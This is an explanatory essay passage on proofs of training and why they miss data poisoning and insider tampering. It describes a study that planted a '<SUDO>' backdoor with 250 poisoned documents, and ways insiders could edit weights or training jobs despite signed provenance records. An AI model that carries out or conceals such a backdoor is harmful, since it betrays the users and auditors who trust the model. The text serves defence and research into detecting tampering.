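A proof of training also doesn't show whether the data were safe. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how little poisoned data an attacker needs. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

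Each poisoned document began with text from an ordinary one, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

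The 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Anyone who can get 250 web pages into a training set could supply them. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Gibberish is easy to teach, and it isn't clear that so few documents would be enough to teach something subtler, such as writing insecure code, or to poison much larger models. The researchers did see a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

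Every method in the table would accept a model trained this way, because the trainer did run the declared program on the declared data. Researchers who work on proofs of training generally set this problem aside. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), for instance, assumes an authenticated dataset and excludes attackers who can choose or forge it. The paper describes this scope as consistent with earlier work.

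Donaghy and colleagues' audit lets people be certain what published data a model was trained on. They argue that it also lets people be certain which biases the model may contain, but the training set has 332 million documents, too many for anyone to read. If 250 of them were poisoned, someone who read 10,000 at random would have a 99% chance of seeing none of the poisoned ones.

The record becomes more useful once somebody suspects a particular trigger. An investigator can search the whole dataset for it, trace the documents' sources and identify other models trained on the same files. This can work for private data too. ZkAudit, described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, lets a trainer commit to the data and then prove the answers to an auditor's questions about it. The auditor could ask how many documents contain a certain string, but would first need to know the string.

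### Insiders

An employee of the producer may be able to add documents directly to the training set before anyone hashes it, change the training program, or edit the finished weights just before the company signs them, so they don't need to plant web pages.

The last of these is the easiest to expose. The training system can hash the weights as soon as training ends, and the company can refuse to sign any file with a different digest. Companies usually process a model further before releasing it, so each stage needs its own record. Here is an example with shortened digests.

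| stage | input | output |
|---|---|---|
| main training | data 4f2a, program 91c0 | weights 7be3 |
| safety training | weights 7be3, data a06d | weights c518 |
| rounding to lower precision | weights c518 | weights 2d9f |
| signing | weights 2d9f | signed release |

If someone edits the model after safety training, the rounding stage starts from weights with a new digest, say e771, that no earlier stage lists as its output. Intel Labs offers an open-source tool for keeping such records. In *New Atlas CLI Open Source Tool Manages Machine Learning Model Provenance*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller recommend the tool to organizations that use outsourced or pre-trained models.

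The records are only useful if the insider can't write them, so the system that runs each stage should create and sign the record, using a key that the people who submit jobs can't access. Even then, an insider can put a malicious change in the job itself. The attackers who broke into Ultralytics did something similar, and the project's release system issued valid records for their malicious software. Signed records identify the program and data that investigators still need to examine.

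Two-person review makes such a change harder to slip in, because a second employee has to approve every change to the training program, every new data source and every request to sign a release. An insider then has to recruit or fool the reviewer, and fooling them should be difficult when the change is short and readable. A script that applies a ROME edit after training would look out of place, and a reviewer would probably ask what it was for.

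Review is much weaker for data and weights because nobody can check them by reading. For weights, the reviewer should instead check that the digest in the signing request matches the record from the previous stage. They should get that record directly from the training system, because a colleague who has edited the weights can also supply a matching digest.

Administrators who can change the training system or its signing key can get around these safeguards. A company can limit their power by requiring two people for those changes as well, and by keeping the records in a public log where no single employee can delete them. Two administrators working together could still plant a backdoor and produce flawless records for it.
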